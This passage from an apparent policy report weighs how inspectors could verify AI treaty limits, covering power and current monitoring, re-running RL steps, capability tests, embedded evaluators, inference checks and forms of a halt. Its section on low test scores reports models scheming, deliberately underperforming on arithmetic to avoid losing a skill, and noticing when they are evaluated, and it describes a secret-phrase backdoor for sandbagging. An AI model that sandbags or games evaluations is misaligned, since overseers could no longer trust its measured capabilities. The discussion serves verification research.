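The clearest sign of training was the update to the weights. The current drops briefly during this step because it is limited by how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. For each kind, they tested a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in current raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the models for which they give figures.

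Both classifiers learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in a 2024 report. The inspector records the permitted work on the operator's own chip and later looks for anything that doesn't match.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learned the normal pattern from some of these recordings, and Kimpson used others to set the alarm threshold. The alarm went off when three of five successive time windows looked abnormal.

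On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and actively ran inference for less than half an hour. The data therefore can't rule out a rate of six false alarms per hour on a busy chip.

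An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the monitor also flagged training runs that discarded every update. Inspectors would have to find out what caused each alarm, and the operator might have an innocent explanation.

The system also depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But when the recordings of normal work lacked idle time and those used to set the threshold included it, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared inference. Inspectors could catch that fault by running some known training, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors be present when the recordings are made and keep testing the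 monitor.

Classifiers have a similar problem with workloads they weren't trained on. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, which they had hardened against disguised workloads, labelled all the prompt-reading in Kimpson's experiment as training. An operator serving many models would run a much wider range of normal workloads than either experiment covered.

### Watching a whole facility

A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so inspectors might prefer a meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large pretraining runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

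The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or speed up, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and looked for the best path through them:

score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames

The path can follow a drifting rhythm, but the penalty stops it from jumping between random peaks. This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

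They then tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but combining a day's recordings still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

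Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They based the training signal on published data but designed the inference signal themselves. Other regular loads, including some kinds of batch inference, can also trigger the detector. The results are a strong reason to test real meters, but they don't show how often an inspector would be right.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

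An inspector who detects training still has to measure how much compute the run used, because the facility might have permission for RL below the cap. Electricity use is an imprecise measure because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), Nvidia A100 chips used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, and between 1.10 and 2.19 even within a single common number format. A chip that used a million joules on arithmetic in that format could therefore have performed anywhere from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 9.1 × 10¹⁷ operations.

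They used this range to calculate how much extra work a meter might fail to reveal:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity:

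0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The last term on the left, 0.26, is the uncertainty in overhead energy. The result means the meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs some number formats faster than the declared one. The formula makes every assumption in the operator's favour, so the true maximum may be lower. In a direct test, however, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping energy use within the range that honest work could produce.

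Inspectors could re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it should take. If they also knew the chip's clock speed, this would reduce the bound from 1.16 to 0.34. No deployable method can yet confirm the clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059.

Even that bound would be too loose for a post-training cap. If it applied to each of 10,000 A100s, a power meter couldn't rule out 10²³ hidden operations in just over six days. With a bound of 0.34, the same number of operations would take about 26 hours. These times assume peak speed, and real training would be slower, but they show why a power meter can't enforce the cap alone.

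### How RL differs from pretraining

None of these experiments included a workload identified as RL:

| Study | Inference tested | Training tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Text generation, image classification and other uses | Supervised training and fine-tuning on up to eight chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Reading text, without generating any | Fine-tuning, with at least one weight update in every recording |
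| Kimpson | Reading prompts and generating text | Training and fine-tuning of one small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated service for customers | Simulated training and fine-tuning with a regular rhythm |

Their implications for RL therefore have to be inferred from their design. Khatri and colleagues' RL system used 64 chips to generate rollouts and 16 to update the weights. A perfect classifier would correctly label the work on the 64 chips as inference. A monitor like Kimpson's would probably accept that work as declared text generation if the operator was already serving the same model to customers.

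The 16 chips that update the weights should be easier to recognise because they still perform backward passes. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's tests resemble this case, since they mixed training with inference on the same chip. The original classifier recognised only 52–60% of that activity, but a hardened one recognised 87–100%, even for mixtures it hadn't been trained on. Chip-level sensors may therefore work for RL if they cover every chip and run continuously, since a random five-second check could easily miss the updates.

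A facility meter is less certain to work. In the October simulations, it detected training that made up only a fifth of the AI load, which is also the share of chips that Khatri and colleagues used for updates. But the simulated training had a steady rhythm, whereas RL updates can come in bursts if the training chips have to wait for long rollouts to finish. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly exclude training without regular, synchronised steps.

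Network limits would also be less effective. If an 8-billion-parameter model stores each weight in two bytes, its weights take up 16 gigabytes. In ordinary pretraining across several groups of chips, each group has to exchange about that much data at every step, or roughly once a second.

In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one RL step produces up to 11 million tokens. Even with a probability recorded for each token, they take up less than 0.1 gigabytes. The rollout chips also need the new weights, which add 16 gigabytes. 80 H100s running at 10% of peak speed would take about 90 seconds per step, so the connection would carry around a ninetieth as much data per second as in pretraining. Limiting bandwidth enough to stop this training could also interfere with ordinary inference, because operators need to load new models onto their chips.

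Permitted training also makes hidden training harder to detect. If the operator has declared a small RL run, inspectors expect to see weight updates. They must then determine whether the run was larger than declared, and the power experiments provide only a rough answer.

### Re-running an RL run

Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work to answer questions that sensors can't. For an RL run, the operator would save the rollouts, rewards, random seeds and copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would pick a step at random and load the model from just before it. They would check that this model produces the recorded rollouts, grade them again, repeat the update, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

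This would show that the weights changed in the declared way and how much computation the step needed. Inspectors could also trace the saved copies back to identify the starting model. If that model was public, they could compare the first copy with the published weights. If the developer had trained on another model's text, inspectors with access to the claimed teacher model could test a sample of the text against it.

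Inspectors can check a random sample of steps instead of repeating the whole run. The chance of finding at least one false step follows the same formula as pass@k. If 5% of the steps are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, and if only 1% are false, it takes about 300 checks to reach the same chance.

Suppose the RL run in the worked budget has 10,000 steps. Repeating 60 steps (0.6% of the run) would take 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1,600 H100 chip-hours at 10% of peak speed. Repeating 300 steps (3%) would take about 8,100 chip-hours. A few hundred trusted chips could finish either check within about a day.

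Storage could be a bigger burden. The text of all 400 billion tokens would take only a few terabytes, but to resume training at a given step, inspectors also need the running averages that guide each update. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, each saved copy of the 30-billion-parameter model takes 360 gigabytes, and 10,000 copies take 3,600 terabytes. Saving every twentieth step reduces this to 180 terabytes, but each check then has to repeat 20 steps. Sixty checks would use 12% of the original compute, or about 32,000 chip-hours.

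The method needs more testing before a treaty could depend on it. Different chips, and even repeated runs on the same chip, can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to decide how closely results must match. Baker and colleagues say that controlling this variation appears to add little overhead for inference, and that the variation was small compared with signs of cheating in some training experiments. RL would add variation if the model used websites or other tools that change over time. Inspectors might have to replay saved responses from those tools and check separately that the responses were genuine.

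Inspectors must also guard against invented records. In pretraining, one defence is to put the training data in a random order that the operator can't choose. This doesn't work for RL, because the model creates its own data as it learns. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine how the operator generated the data, but researchers have tested such defences in only a few experiments.

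Re-running declared work can't by itself reveal an undeclared run. To find one, inspectors have to compare the declared work with the total time that the chips were active. RL makes this comparison difficult because its efficiency varies so much. At Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% of peak speed, the run in the worked budget could take anywhere from 135,000 to 540,000 chip-hours without any hidden work. An inspector who knew only the FLOP total couldn't tell whether the extra hours came from inefficiency or hidden work. Repeating a sample of steps on the same kind of hardware would narrow the range considerably by showing how long they should take.

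Inspectors could also refuse to let a facility serve any model at scale without a verified training history, a check that Baker and colleagues list. An operator who trained a model in secret could not then offer it openly from a declared data centre, but could still copy the weights and use them elsewhere.

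## Verifying a limit on capability

A treaty could limit what an AI system can do instead of how much compute went into it. For example, it could ban any system that completes 80% of hacking tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. Such a limit would apply however the system gained the ability, but inspectors would have to verify much more than chip use. In AISI's tests, the best models managed two-hour tasks at that success rate with 2.5 million tokens and 14-hour tasks with 50 million. A model with those results would break the ten-hour limit only with the larger token budget.

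### What inspectors would need to know

| What to verify | Evidence | Who has it | Can a foreign inspector check it without taking secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage (all the models it descends from) | Saved copies of the weights, training logs | The developer and the owners of any teacher models | Partly, by re-running sampled steps on a trusted cluster |
| Source of the training data | Datasets, purchase records, API logs | The developer, data sellers and teachers' owners | Only weakly |
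| Total later training | Logs of each run, chip-hours | The developer and the data centre | For declared runs, but not for copies trained elsewhere |
| Scaffold and tools | Source code, session logs | The developer, its customers and other software companies | For a scaffold the operator hands over, but not for other people's |
| Inference per task and overall | Token counts, bills | Whoever runs the model | Partly, since the counts reveal little but come from the operator |

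For each saved version of a model, the developer could give inspectors a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and it stops the developer from later passing off a different version as the original. Inspectors would still have to re-run part of the training to confirm that one version was trained from another.

Distillation adds branches to a model's lineage, and a full lineage would need records for every teacher. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Re-running a training step can show that a certain text produced the new weights, but not who wrote it. The teacher's owner might know from its API logs, if it still has them. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some customers, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. A treaty would have to require longer storage,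 which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

The student's developer and the teacher's owner could compare hashes of passages without showing each other the text, but rewording a passage would defeat the comparison. Caparelli Piochi suggests addressing distillation by having developers disclose where a model's abilities came from, which relies on their honesty.

Inspectors can add up the declared training, but someone may train a copy of the weights elsewhere. Such training can be brief, as with the s1 fine-tuning run, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip could report or restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could supply overlapping parts of the design, so that neither has to trust the other's parts. They warn that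 hiding a large development project would take many compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning.

Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of testing at least one. If it slipped in 16, the number of chips that s1 needed, the chance would be 1.6%. The plan also includes checks other than sampling, such as cameras in the factories.

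A scaffold is easier to test than to list. The operator could run the scaffold in its own building, and inspectors could supply the tasks and grade the results without reading the code. But outsiders build scaffolds too. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex one that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025. They argue that a company whose product is far more capable than its base model should share responsibility for evaluating it, but admit that such companies would be hard to find among the many that use AI models.

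### Testing at several inference budgets

AISI's two results can illustrate how a limit depends on the inference budget. If task length grows as a power of the number of tokens, the curve through both points is:

task length ≈ 2 hours × (tokens / 2.5 million)^0.65

| Tokens per attempt | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours (measured) |
| 10 million | 5 hours |
| 30 million | 10 hours |
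| 50 million | 14 hours (measured) |
| 100 million | 22 hours (extrapolated) |

The other rows are only rough, because two points can't establish the shape of a curve. An evaluator would need to test a model at many budgets and report the whole curve, along with the scaffold, the number of answers allowed and any feedback the model received. The evaluator should also define in advance what counts as flattening, and report the budget at which it happens. For example, the curve could count as flat from the point after which two doublings of the budget add less than the margin of error. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator should report that no plateau was found.

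Caparelli Piochi would require developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for a single call, and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would prevent a developer from testing a model at low effort and selling it at high effort. But an agent can use 50 million tokens on one task by making 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each, so the declaration would have to cover whole tasks.

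No developer can declare a maximum for a model with public weights, because anyone can run it for as long as they like. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute ceiling. The parties to a treaty might test what a small group could do with $10,000 and a month. They would have to update the test as inference becomes cheaper.

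### Why a low score proves little

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores and wrote that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk. AISI's later results also depended heavily on the setup, improving sharply when models received feedback on their answers.

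A model may also do worse on purpose. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests in December 2024 of six leading models, several of which schemed when the instructions strongly pushed them towards a goal. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic score fell from 99% to 34% when it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the group's joint work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation changes how models behave. These studies show that models could underperform on tests, but not how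 often this would distort a dangerous-capability test.

A capability limit would give developers, who now compete for high scores, a new reason to cheat by scoring low. A developer could train a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Inspectors could respond by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few examples of the task. A sudden jump in the score would suggest a hidden ability, but the model might instead have learned the task during fine-tuning.

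Even an accurate result can quickly go out of date, because a short fine-tuning run like s1's can greatly improve a model. Inspectors could use a hash to detect a change in the weights, but the hash wouldn't show that someone had added a better tool. Goemans and colleagues also expect problems from continual learning, where a model keeps updating its weights while people use it. Such a model would soon differ from the version inspectors had tested.

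Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement as well as data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A treaty would need to specify who decides such cases and whether training must stop in the meantime.

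### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access that inspectors would need. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with employee-like access, which he called the key step for verifying any commitment to slow AI development.

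Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also supplies equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

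A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Three of the arrangements have published terms on both access and publication:

| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | Redactions |
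|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Its risk assessments, without an Anthropic veto | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including an account of what it couldn't assess | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
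| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Findings on released models only | OpenAI can request them, but a board committee receives the full report |

METR's work at OpenAI is the closest thing to an inspection of RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest RL run so far. An inspector would need the same records to trace a model's lineage, but METR will use them to look for misbehaviour, not to add up FLOP or measure the model against a capability limit.

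Secrecy can keep readers from seeing much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe how they affected the report, so readers at least know that the public evidence is incomplete.

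A treaty partner would probably want more than that. Inspectors would need information about compute and training to verify a model's history, and Anthropic treats both as commercially sensitive. A rival government might not trust the conclusions of evaluators the company had chosen. But if it sent its own experts with an employee's access, they could learn training methods and would still know them after they left. A mixed team could work inside the facility and report only whether the system complied, but both governments would have to trust the team.

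Companies also control these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which could prevent the group from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). A treaty would have to give inspectors legal rights of access that a company couldn't withdraw.

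### Overseeing a model in use

If a system complies only below a certain inference budget, someone has to enforce that budget. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The ratings describe whether commercial providers already use the basic technology, not whether it would withstand cheating. Those most relevant to a capability limit are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use in an inspection | Main weakness |
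|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | In use now | Measures the inference budget | The operator produces the counts |
| Running a model in a secure hardware enclave | 2–3 years | Confirms which model and code ran | Inspectors must trust the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | 5–10 years | Confirms which model wrote a reply | Takes a lot of extra compute |
| Reports of capability tests | In use now | Record the test and the result | Providers don't sign them cryptographically |
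| Rate limits | In use now | Restrict tokens per account | Users can combine accounts |
| Off-switch | In use now | Stops a system that breaks the limit | The operator controls it |

Token counting is the most mature method. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter each request and count reasoning tokens separately. But one task can involve many requests, accounts and companies. Current rate limits are also far too loose for this purpose. At Anthropic's highest limit, 10 million input tokens a minute, a customer could use up AISI's 50-million-token budget in five minutes.

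Ansari also judged each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as a user or the company running the model. Token counting was adequate against three of the twelve, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two, and didn't apply to the rest. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state running its own model, which is a serious problem for a treaty meant to check states. The ratings are rough, since a second rater reviewed the readiness of only seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five.

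One of the ratings already looks too cautious. In November, two months after Ansari's paper, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model generated a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token.

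The operator first commits to a set of weights by publishing a 6.5-megabyte file, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare. For a 1,024-token request, the operator then produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which an inspector can check in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary inference.

That is too expensive for every reply but not for a random sample. As with re-run training steps, 300 checks would probably be enough to catch an operator that used an undeclared model for 1% of replies. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, so the whole sample would take:

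300 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes

Inspectors could use these proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the operator is serving. The proofs wouldn't show how the model was trained, or reveal replies that the operator left off the list. The developers also can't guarantee that the running code matches the protocol they proved secure.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for suspicious use by combining three signals: a customer's identity, an automated check for dangerous content and a sudden rise in inference. The researchers doubt that heavy use will remain unusual enough to stand out, and privacy law may prevent much of the monitoring. If a customer rents chips and runs its own model, the cloud company might not be able to check the content at all without better privacy technology.

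### Testing before training ends

The main objection to a capability limit is that nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favors limiting compute instead for this reason. One reply is that evaluators can test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and stop the run before the model reaches the limit.

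Outside groups already test checkpoints. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported this since GPT-4. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) say assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. In July 2026, Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 with its pre-release checkpoints in tests for deception and sabotage.

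How well this works depends on how often inspectors test. In the earlier RL example, the success rate is 22% after 1,000 chip-hours and 54% after 10,000, so inspectors who tested only at those two points would miss most of the rise. If they tested each time the compute doubled, the rate would never rise by more than about 12 percentage points between tests. Real runs could improve more suddenly, especially on a narrow skill.

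Early checkpoints can also be misleading, because a model still in pretraining hasn't had the RL that may later make it much better at the dangerous task. Inspectors could give a copy a short course of RL and a good scaffold before testing it, but the full RL run might improve the model further. Training would also have to pause until the results of long agent tests were ready.

A safety margin would help. If the limit were set at ten-hour hacking tasks, inspectors could stop training once a model could complete five-hour ones. The margin would have to cover both progress between tests and any ability the testers failed to bring out. If a checkpoint still crossed the limit, the dangerous weights would already exist, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a model out. Inspectors would therefore need to have controls on copying the weights in place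 before testing began.

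## Whether a full halt closes the gap

A full halt seems to avoid the trouble of measuring capability. If countries agree to stop improving AI, nobody has to work out how much RL or distillation has added. But people use "halt" and "pause" for agreements that leave very different activities running. Four versions cover most of the range:

| Version | RL | Distillation | Scaffolds and inference | What inspectors must verify |
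|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new large pretraining runs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | That no large pretraining run is under way |
| The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Up to 10²³ FLOP per run on existing models | Under the same cap, which few runs approach | Allowed | The size and methods of training runs, and that nobody is doing banned research |
| No weight updates at all | Banned | Banned | Allowed | That no model's weights change |
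| AI chips switched off | Stops | Stops | Stop, except on hardware outside the ban | That every chip is off |

All four also require inspectors to find chips that nobody has declared.

### Stopping large pretraining runs

This version of the ban is the easiest to check because a large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. But a developer could move its whole pretraining budget into RL. It could also continue pretraining an old model and call the work fine-tuning, so inspectors would need a way to tell the two apart. The ban would have allowed OpenAI's 20-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because OpenAI apparently built everything in that range on one base model.

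A freeze on pretraining loss would have much the same weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple form of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity (a measure that falls as loss falls) for at least a few months. Pachocki had acknowledged that such a limit misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter "z" would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think the freeze would be useful, but less useful than other ways of slowing AI development.

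### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently tried a small, voluntary version of a pretraining halt. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models.

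Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). RL, distillation and inference could therefore continue, and customers kept their access to current models. However, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment and safeguards work, which may have slowed all three.

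A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle the question without records of how Anthropic uses its chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how far the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate implies that Anthropic would make up more than 90% of the lost time.

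Lifland notes that research and development didn't stop. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms for the postponed run and use the idle chips for experiments or RL on existing models.

The same model gives larger effects for a rule on how companies use their new AI models. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. If it kept doing this while AI gradually took over AI research, Lifland expects that full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even repeated waits have limited effects because researchers can keep using the previous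 model, which is only slightly weaker.

These estimates all depend on one uncertain model, and the two-to-three-day figure describes a single short delay at one company. A permanent worldwide ban on large pretraining runs would slow progress much more, because RL works better on a stronger base model and developers could not simply do the large run later.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He doesn't present the delay as a step towards a full halt. Lifland would prefer to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

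### What the draft agreement still permits

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which they describe as a halt, would still allow inference, as well as training below its caps. For any run above 10²² FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, and the agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Leading labs probably use much more RL than the post-training cap allows, but the cap still permits enough RL to turn a public base model into a reasoning model.

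The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, in five years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If restrictions cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would achieve only what takes 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Nobody has established how much a research ban would slow the trend, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the question to future work.

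Sudden advances could cause more trouble than steady progress. One estimate is that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues worry especially about methods that would make much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because they could appear with little warning.

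But the draft seems to leave research on scaffolds largely unrestricted. Its definition of methods used to create frontier models includes post-training but excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Inspectors could still object to a scaffold under the general ban on activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but they would have to argue each case.

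Chip monitoring alone can't enforce a research ban, because a new idea may take little computation to develop. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### Banning every weight update

A stricter agreement could forbid any change to a model's weights. This would ban RL and distillation at any scale. People could still write better prompts, build scaffolds, use more inference compute and let agents keep notes between sessions.

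Companies could prepare for the end of the ban, too. Generating rollouts counts as inference, so a developer could spend years collecting its model's best solutions without changing the model's weights. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model that learns from its own correct answers, generating the attempts takes about 87% of the compute in each round, so the developer would have to postpone only the remaining 13%, or do it in secret.

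A total ban would have serious drawbacks. Developers couldn't use training to fix a safety flaw, and under a broad definition of AI, they also couldn't update spam filters or medical imaging systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Similar exceptions to a total ban would again require inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden training.

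### Switching the chips off

A shutdown of AI chips would stop RL, distillation and inference on all the hardware it covered, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the chips were doing. *How to Catch a GPU* treats shutdown as a reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

*How to Catch a GPU* covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, so some AI would still run on those after a full halt. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a high-end gaming card, and distillation has made some models of that size very good at mathematics. They are nowhere near superintelligence, but a shutdown would leave people with far more capable small models than they had a few years ago.

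A shutdown would also end most current uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep those uses, even though a country with working AI chips could break the agreement faster than one that had to build new chips.

### What a halt makes easier

A halt is easier to verify than a post-training cap when inspectors only have to determine whether any training took place. Under a cap, they have to estimate how much compute a run used, and an operator can hide extra training behind a declared run. If all training is illegal, one confirmed weight update is a violation, regardless of how much compute it used or what the model learned.

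Inspectors could record a hash of every permitted model on the first day of a total training ban. The list should never change, so they wouldn't have to trace how new models descend from earlier ones. They could then use cryptographic proofs like FlashProve on a random sample of replies to check that a declared data centre served only models on the list.

The draft agreement gets less of this benefit because it permits training. Inspectors still have to count FLOP, check the methods and notice when several small runs belong together. Even under a total ban, sensors would sometimes miss training or raise false alarms.

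Stopping progress at the frontier also limits what student models can learn from stronger teacher models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the US alone would slow China too, because the US models that Chinese companies distill from would be less capable. In a worldwide halt, distillation would mostly spread existing abilities to smaller and cheaper models. It could go beyond existing abilities if a developer combined several specialised teachers or found a way for a model to keep teaching itself.

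### What existing models can still do

Any halt that permits inference relies on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or if AI could substantially automate AI development. Their draft focuses on training, and they admit that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures".

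The measures would have to be invasive because dangerous work can look like ordinary use. A research project that used a billion tokens would be only a thousandth of one day's traffic for the service in the worked budget. Inspectors wouldn't notice it by counting tokens or measuring electricity. They would have to examine what customers and agents were writing, which would expose a great deal of private and commercial information.

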